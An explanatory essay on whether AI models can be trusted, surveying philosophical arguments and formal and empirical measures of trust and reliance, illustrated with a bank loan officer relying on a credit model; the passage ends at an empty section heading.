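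For the third step, Ryan argues that developers can program a system to imitate emotional reactions, but that its decisions don't matter to it. He discusses a story in which Herman Tavani imagines rushing his wife to hospital in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani orders the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. He feels let down, but admits that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's software left it no choice. Ryan sets general AI aside as speculative and limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, which clearly includes a credit model.

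If the argument works, models are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues say that, on this view, calling a model either one is like giving colours to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", even though the group's guidelines were built around it.

### Who is responsible when a model fails?

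In its 2019 guidelines, the expert group asked for every actor and process around a system, including the technology, to be trustworthy. Ryan also worries that in practice this diverts responsibility from the companies that develop and use AI, because it treats the system as something that could answer for its own conduct.

Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, however autonomous those products are. It would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision. Likewise, a bank that wrongly refuses an applicant should not be able to blame the model, since people at the bank chose it and decided how to use it.

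This worry is about the effects of talking about trust in AI, so it needs evidence. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought they could assess AI agents for trustworthiness were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. That counts against the idea that the word "trust" itself confuses people, but it is less relevant to how a company's lawyers or publicists might use it. A company could also try to escape blame without mentioning trust, by calling its system "autonomous".

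### Trust without motives

Durán and Pozzi distinguish philosophers who hold that trusting AI is impossible, undesirable or both from those who defend it, whom they sort into four groups. The first group credits AI with a limited form of agency. The second treats trust as a rational choice without moral expectations, and the third treats it as a grant of discretion. The fourth redirects trust to the people behind the system.

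Only the defence from agency claims that models have what trust requires. Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI has agency in a weak sense. They use Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. They count the key as an agent in that setting because it helps to keep the door locked, and they argue that if a key can be an agent, so can an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this minimal agency is enough to meet the moral expectations that come with trust, and they seem to be right, since people don't blame a key for what it does.

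C. Thi Nguyen (2022) instead denies that the extra factor has to be a motive or a responsibility. He accepts that trust is more than reliance, but locates the difference in the person who trusts. To trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude, which means being disposed to accept at once that it will come through and to deflect questions about whether it will. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and people can trust the ground they walk on. (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò defend a similar account, in which trust is reliance without monitoring.)

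Suppose the loan officer opens every file in her first month to check whether the credit score makes sense, but after a year she approves low-risk applicants on the score alone. She relied on the model throughout, but on Nguyen's account she trusts it only once she stops asking whether each score is right. If she had to use the scores but kept wanting to check them, she would be relying on the model while distrusting it.

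Nguyen's account has trouble with some cases involving people. Viehoff points out that it implies Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped thinking about whether he would appear. He also cites Emma Gordon, who describes people who seem to trust someone while still monitoring him. Betrayal is another difficulty, since a rope cannot betray anyone. Viehoff suggests on Nguyen's behalf that failed trust essentially involves a milder emotion, the shock of having a settled expectation suddenly reversed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something stronger than disappointment. A teacher who trusted a student to keep an appointment may only be annoyed when he misses it, so even between people, failed trust does not always involve betrayal.

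The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes does occur between people and machines, and researchers could observe it by measuring how often users check a machine's output. His account does not imply that the attitude is a good one. The officer who no longer opens the files saves time if the model meets its contract, but she is very unlikely to notice if it stops meeting it.

### Trust in the people behind the model

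Philip Nickel (2022) keeps the moral side of trust but denies that the trusted thing must itself bear the responsibility. On his account, we trust something when we give it discretion over a matter we value, and expect both that it will do its job and that it ought to. A physician might let an AI system estimate how likely her patients are to need intensive care after surgery. She gives it some of her own discretion and expects it to work as it should. If it doesn't, she blames its designers, who were obliged to make it work.

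Durán and Pozzi, like Viehoff, ask whether a user is trusting the system at all. Viehoff argues that if you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you trusted the engineer's competence or goodwill, not the phone.

Margit Sutrop (2019) accepts this consequence. She holds that when we speak of trust in AI, we are really speaking of trust in the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. She therefore disputes none of the argument's premises and denies only that talk of trusting AI must be a mistake, since it can be shorthand for trusting those people and institutions. Ryan could agree with much of this. He says that eBay's customers trust the company to deal with fraud but merely rely on its website and recommendation algorithms.

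Durán and Pozzi object that the developers of a learning system cannot always foresee how it will go wrong. A patient may feel let down by a misdiagnosis that none of the engineers could have expected. The reverse problem matters more for the loan officer. She might be right to trust the credit model's developers, who are honest and skilled and tested it carefully, and the model might still fail in a recession. Their trustworthiness is some evidence that the model will meet its contract, but it does not settle the question.

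Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, extend the account from developers to a network of users, designers, producers and regulators. They treat trust between people as the original case and apply the word to artefacts by analogy. On their view, we can say that we trust a model's output because we trust the process that led to it and the people who organised that process. They concede that even sophisticated machines are not trustworthy in themselves, so they too accept the argument's premises, but they reject the assumption that trust must have a single object, either the machine or a person.

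Regulators would then have to look beyond the model, for example at who supplied its data. But the network around a model is hard to assess. Even a bank with good engineers and a conscientious regulator could have a bad model, so the officer would still need to know about the model itself. Caltagirone and colleagues themselves recommend that new AI regulation concentrate on reliability problems rather than on how to increase trust.

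### Choosing a concept of trust

Viehoff thinks the nature of the extra factor is partly a matter of choice, whereas both sides so far have treated it as something to discover. He compares the dispute to astronomers' 2006 decision to adopt a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because of the definition's explanatory power. This approach, called conceptual engineering, replaces the question of what trust is with that of which concept of trust would serve people best.

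He says such a concept should separate trust from reliance, help to explain why people cooperate, account for how people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He compares concepts that restrict trust to agents with concepts like Nguyen's that do not, and finds neither kind clearly better, provided that everyone knows which one is in use. For example, we can understand how trust motivates people if we expect them to respond to it, and how people get more done by not checking everything if we think of trust as unquestioning reliance.

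The danger Ryan describes arises when people apply the word "trust" to machines but keep associations that only fit people. Viehoff points out that people could remove this mismatch either by no longer applying the word to machines or by changing what they mean by it.

Viehoff leans towards the second because it lets people distrust machines. If trusting a model is a category mistake, then so is distrusting it, and all anyone can do is decline to rely on it. But people often have little choice about relying on technology that large companies have built for their own purposes. A loan officer whose head office demands a score on every file has to rely on the model, but she can still usefully tell the head office that she distrusts it. Viehoff admits that this benefit might not outweigh the risk that talk of trust makes people gullible. Whether it does depends partly on facts about how people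 use words that nobody has yet established.

### What this means for a formal definition

Apart from the claim about minimal agency, these replies change what trust requires or what it is directed at, rather than pointing to something in a model that Ryan overlooked. Ryan's conclusion is therefore hard to avoid for the kind of trust he has in mind, but researchers can still study a different attitude under the same name. Lee and See, for example, define trust without mentioning motives or responsibility, and Ryan would call what they describe reliance.

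If motive is essential to trust, no measure of performance can fully capture trust. Two employers might treat their staff equally well for twenty years, one out of conviction and the other out of fear of the law. Any score based on their conduct would be the same for both, yet only the first deserves trust in Ryan's sense. Likewise, two models with identical outputs would get identical scores on every test, even if they differed in other ways.

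But part of the difference between the employers does concern performance. If Parliament repealed the law, the frightened employer would probably start treating his staff badly and the other would not. People care about motives partly because motives help predict behaviour in new conditions. For a model, this is the problem of distribution shift, which researchers can study without deciding whether a model can have motives. Performance does not cover the rest of the extra factor, such as whether anyone has wronged the staff and whom they may blame.

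If the extra factor is not essential, or if it belongs to the people around the model, the question about the model itself is what evidence would justify the loan officer in relying on it to meet its contract. Durán and Pozzi consider two sources of such evidence, an understanding of the model's inner workings and a record of reliable methods, which they call computational reliabilism. They also note that all defenders of trust in AI require the system to be reliable to some degree. Ryan, who thinks reliance is all we can have, also needs to know whether the system is reliable.

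Hawley's idea of commitment suggests that a formal definition would have to name whoever made the promise as well as state the contract, because the officer cannot take her complaint to the model if too many low-risk applicants default.

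## How has trust been put into formal terms?

Jacovi, Miller, Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg start from Hawley's idea that people trust someone to keep a commitment. They hold that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep to some contract, and their definitions separate trust that depends on how good the model is from trust that has other causes. Other researchers have quantified the chance that a model will keep its contract, or measured how much a person trusts it by how little she checks its work.

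### Risk and an explicit contract

Jacovi and Miller define a person H's trust in a model M with respect to a contract C. H trusts M if H perceives M as trustworthy to C, meaning capable of keeping it, and accepts being vulnerable to what M does. If H perceives no risk, there is no trust.

A risk here is an event that H does not want and that may or may not happen, and H has to recognise both that it is unwanted and that it is uncertain. A loan officer who believes the credit model cannot be wrong does not trust it in this sense, even if she is happy to use it.

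This condition rules out a good deal of research. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a wrong answer would not harm them, does not measure trust. Jacovi and Miller illustrate this with seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for research on interpretable language models. They considered how much effort each task would take people, using text length as a rough guide, and whether a mistake would do any harm. They set the boundaries by judgement, and only two or three of the tasks had both enough effort and enough potential for harm. One was to determine from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had made a difference.

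H distrusts M if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and refuses to be vulnerable to it for that reason. Someone who has never thought about M lacks trust in it but does not distrust it.

Jacovi and Miller insist that developers state the contract explicitly, because a user may otherwise rely on a promise nobody made. They suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines, which list seven requirements, including privacy, accountability and technical robustness. They like the word "contract" because it implies the developer has an obligation.

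The definitions use "trust" only when the user attributes intent to the system, and "reliance" otherwise. Little else in them depends on this distinction, so Ryan could accept most of them as definitions of reliance.

### Warranted trust and the intervention test

Jacovi and Miller call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Formally, a person H's trust in a model M is warranted if it is theoretically possible to change M's capability to maintain a contract C in a way that also changes H's trust. Otherwise, the trust is unwarranted.

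Sociologists usually judge trust by its outcome and consider it justified if nobody betrayed it. Jacovi and Miller judge it by what caused it, so a user's trust in a model can be unwarranted even if the model never fails. They think this stricter standard suits machines better than people because machines' capabilities are well defined. A capable and willing person may still break a promise because he caught a cold, and it is hard to say whether that makes him untrustworthy.

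The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure that trust again.

Suppose two loan officers, Anna and Ben, each decide 200 old applications with the help of the credit model, which shows its scores on an attractive screen. After each decision they learn whether the borrower repaid, and they lose part of a bonus for every bad loan, so both run a risk. Among the applicants the model marks as low risk, 3 per cent defaulted, just within the contract's limit. When the researchers ask how far they trust the model to keep to that contract, on a scale from 0 to 100, both officers answer 80.

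The researchers then secretly swap in a model whose low-risk applicants default 15 per cent of the time. They leave the screen unchanged and run another 200 applications. Anna has been checking the repayments and now answers 35. Ben was impressed by the charts and still answers 80.

Jacovi and Miller take the size of the change in trust as a sign of how much of it was warranted. Anna's trust changed by 45 points and Ben's did not change, although their first answers gave no way to tell them apart. To confirm that the screen caused Ben's trust, the researchers could restore the good model, give him a plain screen, and see whether his answer falls.

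The timing of the swap matters. Suppose a third officer, Carla, trusts the model because she has read an independent audit of it. If the researchers then replace it with a worse model and show her nothing new, her trust will not change, and she will look just like Ben. But her trust does depend on how good the model is, because a worse model would have had a worse audit. To test her fairly, the researchers would have to audit the worse model too and give her the results. Without that second audit, the experiment would make her trust look unwarranted, even though it is warranted under the definition, which covers changes that are possible in theory.

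Warranted trust also doesn't have to be calibrated, although Jacovi and Miller mention that researchers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. If Anna's answer had fallen only from 80 to 70, the model's trustworthiness would still have affected it, but she would have far too much trust in a model with five times the permitted default rate. Ben's 80 may have been about right for the original model by luck. Read literally, the definition even counts trust as warranted if it rises when the model gets worse, so a test should check the direction and size of the change.

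Jacovi and Miller wrote that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust were underdeveloped. They cited an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists were prone to unwarranted trust despite knowing some of the mathematics behind the models.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic causes

Trustworthiness can cause trust only if some sign of it reaches the user. Jacovi and Miller distinguish two routes.

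Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process must match her prior views about how it should. A loan officer might see that, as she would expect, missed payments lower an applicant's score and the number of commas in his covering letter doesn't affect it. If a user has no views about how to do a task, she cannot intrinsically trust even a very simple model. A layman may easily follow a small decision tree for a specialised medical problem, but he can't tell whether its branches are sensible.

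Misleading explanations cannot produce intrinsic trust, because the definition requires the user to understand the model's true process. But they may produce a feeling that she can't distinguish from intrinsic trust. The model's process may also match her prior views when those views are wrong. If she believes that a firm handshake shows a reliable borrower, a model that uses handshake firmness to predict repayment will seem sound to her.

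Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. People trust a doctor extrinsically if he has a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for its rigorous examinations. For a model, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's record since deployment, or its results on test sets. Interpretability mainly supports intrinsic trust, and Jacovi and Miller think explanation may be uniquely suited to giving ordinary users that kind of trust. But a user can have warranted extrinsic trust without understanding the model at all.

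### The probability that a model will keep its contract

Anna may know that her trust is warranted and still wonder how much trust the evidence supports. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, expresses that amount as a probability. He treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers as part of the input, and he warns against thinking of it as a person.

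A contract in his sense consists of a data distribution, a set of tasks and a success function. The distribution describes the cases the model will meet. Each task measures something about the model's behaviour on those cases, and the success function turns the measurements into 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Suppose the bank also has a model that reads salaries from scanned payslips. The data distribution is the payslips that applicants will send next year. The task is to compare each salary the model reads with the true one. The success function returns 1 if the model misreads fewer than 1 payslip in 1,000, and 0 otherwise.

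The contractual trustworthiness score is then

P(S = 1 | B),

the probability that the model succeeds on the contract, given the evidence B. Shen calls the items of evidence behaviour certificates. Each pairs a fact with a conclusion about how the model will behave. Some come from running the model on new data and others from how developers built it. If they trained the payslip model on rotated images, for example, it can probably read a crooked scan.

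The score is subjective, so two people with different evidence may reasonably have different scores for the same model. Shen formalises how trustworthy a person should judge the model to be, which provides a standard to compare with the person's actual trust. The score is not itself an attitude, since an officer could work out a score of 0.95 and still feel uneasy.

To see how the score works, suppose the bank checks 3,000 payslips, chosen independently, and finds no errors. Let θ be the model's unknown failure rate. Before the test, the bank treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ, and from this it follows that, after n trials without a failure,

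P(θ < t) = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹.

With n = 3,000 and t = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹, or about 0.950.

That calculation assumes that the 3,000 payslips resemble next year's. Perhaps they all came from large employers, while many future applicants will send photographs of payslips from small firms. Suppose the bank gives this a 10 per cent chance and thinks that, if it is so, the model is as likely to keep the contract as to break it. The score becomes

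0.9 × 0.950 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.905.

Testing more payslips of the same kind would not help much. Even after a million correct results, the score could not exceed 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. To raise it further, the bank would have to find out whether the sample is representative, for example by collecting payslips from small firms.

The score also depends on the prior. A more pessimistic bank might start as if it had already seen the model fail once. The same 3,000 successes would give a probability of only about 0.80 that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, before accounting for any doubt about the sample. The bank would need about 4,740 successes to reach 0.95. With 10,000 successes, both banks' probabilities would be above 0.999, so a large enough test makes the choice of prior unimportant. But nobody can run such a test when failures are very rare or each trial is expensive.

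Shen recommends pessimistic priors because models often learn shortcuts that work in training but fail elsewhere. He mentions an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. He does not say how pessimistic to be, though 0.80 and 0.95 could lead a bank to different decisions.

The payslip contract is an easy case because the bank can collect payslips and check them, which Shen calls estimation. When people have no sample of the cases a contract covers, or cannot define the tasks precisely, they have to infer the model's behaviour from other data. The credit model's contract concerns loans that will run for the next two years, so its score has to come from past loans. The estimate of how closely the new loans will resemble the past ones could matter more than the number of loans tested.

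### Trust as reliance with little checking

Neither approach measures how much a person trusts a model. Anna and Ben simply reported a number. One group of philosophers looks instead at how much effort people spend on checking.

*Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (Taddeo, 2010) concerns computer programs that buy from and sell to one another. Taddeo argues that trust is a property of the purchase rather than a separate relation between buyer and seller. It saves the buyer from having to research the seller or supervise the sale. The buying program calculates the proportion of similar tasks at which the seller has succeeded, and trust occurs only if this proportion is above a threshold.

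The level of trust, y, depends on the share of its resources, x, that the buyer spends:

y = (1 − 2x)³.

In Taddeo's model, a buyer's trust depends on the share of its resources it spends on supervision. Trust is 1 (full trust) if the buyer spends nothing, 0 (neutral) if it spends half, and −1 (full distrust) if it spends everything. Spending a quarter gives 0.125 on a cubic curve, but Taddeo allows other odd powers to reflect the setting, and the fifth power gives about 0.03. The exact values mean little because the curve was a modelling choice, but the claim that trust falls as supervision rises is useful.

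There can be poor reasons for low supervision. Taddeo extends the idea to people and includes the example of a gullible customer who picks a bank indiscriminately because he doesn't want to think about his bills. He trusts the bank as much as a customer who has read reviews and seen it pay her bills on time.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, add what a person stands to gain or lose. Suppose someone relies on another person or a machine to achieve a goal. Let G be the gain if this succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and m the money she plans to spend on monitoring. Her confidence of success, p(m), rises as she monitors more. The stakes are her expected benefit before paying for the monitoring:

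S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L.

Trust then obeys two axioms. If the other party seems equally reliable, more monitoring means less trust. If the amount of monitoring is the same, higher stakes resulting from greater perceived reliability mean more trust. From these axioms and an assumption about how quickly trust declines, Loi and colleagues derive a family of formulas, one of which is

trust = 1 / (1 + I), where I = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x).

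Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose team is working on a project. Success would gain her company $150,000 and failure would cost it $100,000. Without monitoring, she is 60 per cent confident of success, so her stakes start at $50,000. She plans $65,000 of monitoring, which raises her confidence to 86 per cent and the stakes to $115,000. If her confidence rises in a straight line as monitoring increases, I is the natural logarithm of 115/50, or about 0.83, and her trust is about 0.55. She is highly confident of success but has only a little more than half of full trust, because so much of her confidence depends on monitoring.

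The monitoring raises Claire's expected benefit by exactly what it costs, so she expects to be $50,000 better off with or without it. Her trust could therefore be 0.55 or 1, depending on a choice that does not affect her expected profit. Another formula in the family, with a different value of a free parameter, gives 0.43 for the same plan. To set the parameter, researchers have to ask Claire how much she would trust her team with very little monitoring, so the method still relies partly on people reporting their own trust.

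A loan officer faces a similar trade-off when she can either approve low-risk applicants on the score alone or open their files. Suppose each default costs the bank $10,000 and each check costs $50 of her time. If e is the chance that a low-risk applicant defaults and h is the share of bad loans that a check would catch, checking saves 10,000 × e × h dollars per application on average. Checking is worthwhile if that saving is more than $50. This calculation ignores good applicants whom she would turn away by mistake.

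| Default rate (e) | Expected loss per loan | Saving if checks catch 1 in 10 | Saving if checks catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50 | $5 | $25 |
| 3% | $300 | $30 | $150 |
| 6% | $600 | $60 | $300 |

With a default rate of 0.5 per cent, she should leave the files closed because the model makes so few mistakes that even a good check would cost more than it saved. At 3 per cent, she should also leave them closed if her checks catch only one bad loan in ten, but because the checks are nearly useless. If she still expects the loans to be profitable, Loi and colleagues would put her trust at 1 in both cases, since their formula gives full trust whenever someone plans no monitoring.

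They accept that low monitoring need not indicate trustworthiness. They give the example of someone so bad at taking in corrections that supervising him is a waste of money. If he became more conscientious, it would make sense to supervise him more. They therefore offer their formula only as a measure of trust, and a bank could not use it to judge whether its models are trustworthy.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to connect the monitoring account to trustworthiness. In his example, a lung specialist named Bob follows a diagnostic system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong, but only after spending hours reading its documentation and consulting colleagues. Other doctors do equally well with less effort. Ferrario treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone achieves this appropriate reliance, so the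 other doctors trust the system more than Bob does. Bob's trust can still grow even if his hospital requires him to keep checking, because trust also rises with confidence in the system.

Ferrario also requires reliance to be calibrated, meaning that the system's trustworthiness should cause the reliance. Researchers could investigate this by changing the properties that make the system trustworthy and measuring how reliance changes. This resembles Jacovi and Miller's test, except that researchers would observe what people do and would not first have to agree on what trust is. Ferrario admits that his account does not yet explain how people form the confidence it depends on, and that nobody has systematically tested the account.

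On this account, time spent reading an explanation counts as monitoring the system. Ferrario therefore accepts that adding explanations may lower trust at first, even if they later allow doctors to check less. A short experiment and a long one could give opposite results for the same explanations.

This account is also in tension with the intervention test. Anna's trust responded to the worse model because she watched the repayments. If she had stopped watching, her trust would have been fuller by Loi and colleagues' measure but would no longer have responded to a change in the model. Someone else could watch for her, as an auditor did for Carla, but if nobody does, trust that was once warranted will continue after the model stops performing well.

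### Aims with no single formal version

Jacovi, Miller and Shen all require someone to state the contract, but their definitions provide no way to check whether it is the right one. The hospitals in the pneumonia project could have written a clear contract in Shen's form, with pneumonia patients as the data distribution, predicting deaths as the task, and a minimum accuracy as the measure of success. A model that had learned the asthma rule might still have scored close to 1 under that contract.

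Shen recognises that ethical principles are hard to express in a form a computer can calculate, which has led some researchers to favour interpretability. He thinks people should try harder to state what they want. They can often state some of it, and a score for that part is useful but gives no assurance about the rest.

Fairness, by contrast, has too many definitions. Jacovi and Miller mention several formal measures, including demographic parity, which requires a model to approve the same share of each group, and equalised error rates. They say that each captures a different aspect of fairness and that no solution can satisfy all of them.

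Two of these measures, equal error rates and equal approval rates, can conflict. Suppose 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans, and 100 of the salaried and 300 of the self-employed would default. A perfect model would approve 900 salaried applicants and 700 self-employed ones. Its error rate would be zero in both groups, but its approval rates would be 90% and 70%. To approve 800 from each group, it would have to refuse at least 100 salaried applicants who would have repaid and accept at least 100 self-employed applicants who would default.

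The conflict does not depend on these numbers. Let b be a group's default rate, t the share of good borrowers the model approves and f the share of defaulters it approves. If error rates are equal, t and f are the same for both groups, and the share of each group that the model approves is

t(1 − b) + fb = t − (t − f)b.

When b differs between the groups, these shares can be equal only if t = f, meaning the model approves defaulters at the same rate as everyone else. A bank could satisfy both measures by approving every applicant, but it wouldn't need a model to do that.

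"The model is fair" therefore becomes a contract only once the bank chooses a measure of fairness, and a self-employed applicant may prefer a different one. An explicit contract at least lets him see which measure the bank chose, though a high score on that measure gives him no reason to accept the choice.

### Trusting the evaluation

Even with a clear contract, extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy model. Jacovi and Miller list three assumptions behind any evaluation that judges a model by data. The data must accurately represent the cases they come from, including the correct answers. Those cases must not change much over time. The measurements must match the contract, so that a model passes if and only if it can keep the contract.

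Shen describes a common failure of this kind in early medical models. Developers tested a model on patients from one hospital and concluded that it would work at another, although the evidence supported a conclusion only about the first.

No source of evidence avoids the problem. Data from actual use are the most realistic, but the bank cannot choose which applicants appear in them. It can design a test set to check a particular promise, such as equal accuracy for two groups, though the test set will be less realistic. In the payslip example, the 10 per cent chance that the sample was unrepresentative was a judgement that could not be calculated from the 3,000 trials. The bank could investigate with another study, but would then have to ask whether that study was representative too.

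In practice, people usually take an expert's word eventually. Jacovi and Miller accept this as a source of extrinsic trust, but they treat the choice of which experts to believe as a matter of trust between people, which their definitions do not cover.

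## How is people's trust measured?

Jacovi and Miller's intervention test requires a measure of trust, so Anna and Ben each rated their trust in the credit model from 0 to 100. Most researchers use more elaborate methods. They give people a questionnaire about the system, ask whether they intend to use it, or watch what they do with its advice. These methods can give different results for the same loan officer, and a high score on any of them doesn't show whether the model deserves that trust.

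### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with several statements about a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The most widely used one includes the statements "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings for negative statements, so that a 2 for "deceptive" counts as a 6, and then average all the ratings.

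This questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. Earlier researchers had based their questions on their own theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English whether each was related to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The researchers then dropped words that seemed ambiguous or irrelevant, which left 96.

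Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of automated systems, of other people, or of trust in general. In a third study, participants rated how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used these ratings to sort the words into 12 clusters, then used the clusters to write 12 statements.

The words that people linked most strongly to trust were the ones they linked least to distrust. For automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings was −0.95, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, which is the justification for combining all 12 statements into one score. But this result is about the meanings of words, not people's feelings towards a particular system. A loan officer who trusts the model's scores for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed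 could get the same score as a colleague who has no opinion of the model.

The questionnaire has other known faults. Jian and colleagues tested words, but it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements, according to the entry *Trust in Automation* in George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales. Jian and colleagues also kept some words, such as "familiarity", because earlier questionnaires had used them, even though their own participants had rated those words as unrelated to trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings (*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, 2019). If so, an average of 5 out of 7 at the bank might be partly due to that skew.

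Everett and colleagues point out that trust scales often ask people both whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable. The second question is about perceived trustworthiness. They think it is difficult, and perhaps not even desirable, to separate trust from perceived trustworthiness. Still, an officer could believe the model is reliable but be unwilling to stake her bonus on it.

Researchers commonly check whether people answer the questions on a scale consistently. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and reports a consistency of 0.89 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum. This is good evidence that the four statements measure the same thing, but it can't show that they measure trust rather than, for example, a general liking for computers.

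### Intention to use

Fred Davis's technology acceptance model, published in 1989, uses two beliefs to predict whether a company's staff will use new software. Perceived usefulness is a person's belief that the system would improve her performance at work, and perceived ease of use is her belief that using it would take little effort. Both make her more likely to intend to use the system. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, because people tend to find an easier system more useful. Davis found that use was more closely related to perceived usefulness than to perceived ease of use.

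The model helps to predict acceptance, but it has no variable for whether people's beliefs about the system are true. If the bank switched to the worse model from Ben's experiment, officers would probably rate its usefulness and their intention to use it as highly as before, until they saw the bad loans.

Schemmer and colleagues say that research on AI advice focused for years on getting people to accept more of it. That goal makes sense if the advice is always right, as with a program that does algebra. It also suits an adviser whose interests differ from the client's, such as one who earns a bonus for selling certain financial products. But accepting more advice can make people's decisions worse, as when a doctor accepts a model's advice and misses a cancer she would have found on her own.

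### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly. In most experiments, a participant makes a decision, sees the model's advice, and then decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this sequence. Two simple measures are the agreement fraction (the share of decisions that match the advice) and the switch fraction (the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice).

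When the decision is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the model's estimate:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of default at 10 per cent, the model's estimate is 20, and she settles on 14, the weight of advice is 0.4. If 10 per cent of such applicants default, she would have done better to ignore the model, but the weight would still be 0.4. Agreement and switching also don't take account of whether the advice was right.

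Suppose the officer says yes or no to each of 100 applications, once before seeing the model's recommendation and once after, and never changes her mind when the model agrees with her.

| Her first answer | Model's advice | Her final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
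| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

She is right on 70 applications by herself and 76 after seeing the model's recommendations, while the model is right on 80. The model improved her decisions, but the bank would have done better to let it decide alone. Her final answers agree with the model's on 88 applications, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the two work well together. Someone who agreed with this model 88 times could have been right on anywhere from 68 to 92 applications, depending on which 12 recommendations they rejected. For this reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers should measure how often people follow advice separately from how good their decisions are.

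### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

An older way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The officer accepted 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent. But in 10 of those 16 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person and a model agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement.

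Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the cases where the two agree at first. They argue that it matters ethically whether the model talked someone into a mistake or she would have made it anyway. For the remaining cases, they define two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right. For the officer, this is 12/20 = 0.6.
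- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong. For the officer, this is 4/10 = 0.4.

Reliance counts as "appropriate" here only if the result is better than both the person and the model would achieve alone. The model alone gets 80 cases right. The officer gains 4 by keeping her own decision when the model is wrong and loses 8 by rejecting its advice when it is right, so she ends up with 80 + 4 − 8 = 76. To beat the model, she would need to gain more cases than she lost.

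Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who always kept her first answer would have a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0, and someone who always took the model's answer would have the reverse. Someone who switched to the model's answer in a random 60 per cent of disagreements would on average have a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4, the same as the officer. The officer sided with the model in 60 per cent of disagreements when it was right and in 60 per cent when it was wrong, so her ratios are no evidence that she could tell when it was right. If she could, the two ratios would add up to more than 1.

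Schemmer and colleagues paid 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. The model was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews per person so that its advice was right only half the time. Participants who received the advice without explanations had an average relative AI reliance of 29.59 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.87 per cent. In other words, they gave up a wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time and a right one about 28 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have mostly stuck to their first answers, whatever the model said.

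Asking people to decide before they see the advice may change what they do. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why their participants switched so rarely. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that in many real jobs nobody records a decision before consulting the model. For example, a bank whose officers see the score as soon as they open a file could not calculate the two ratios without changing how they work.

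### Too much reliance or the wrong cases?

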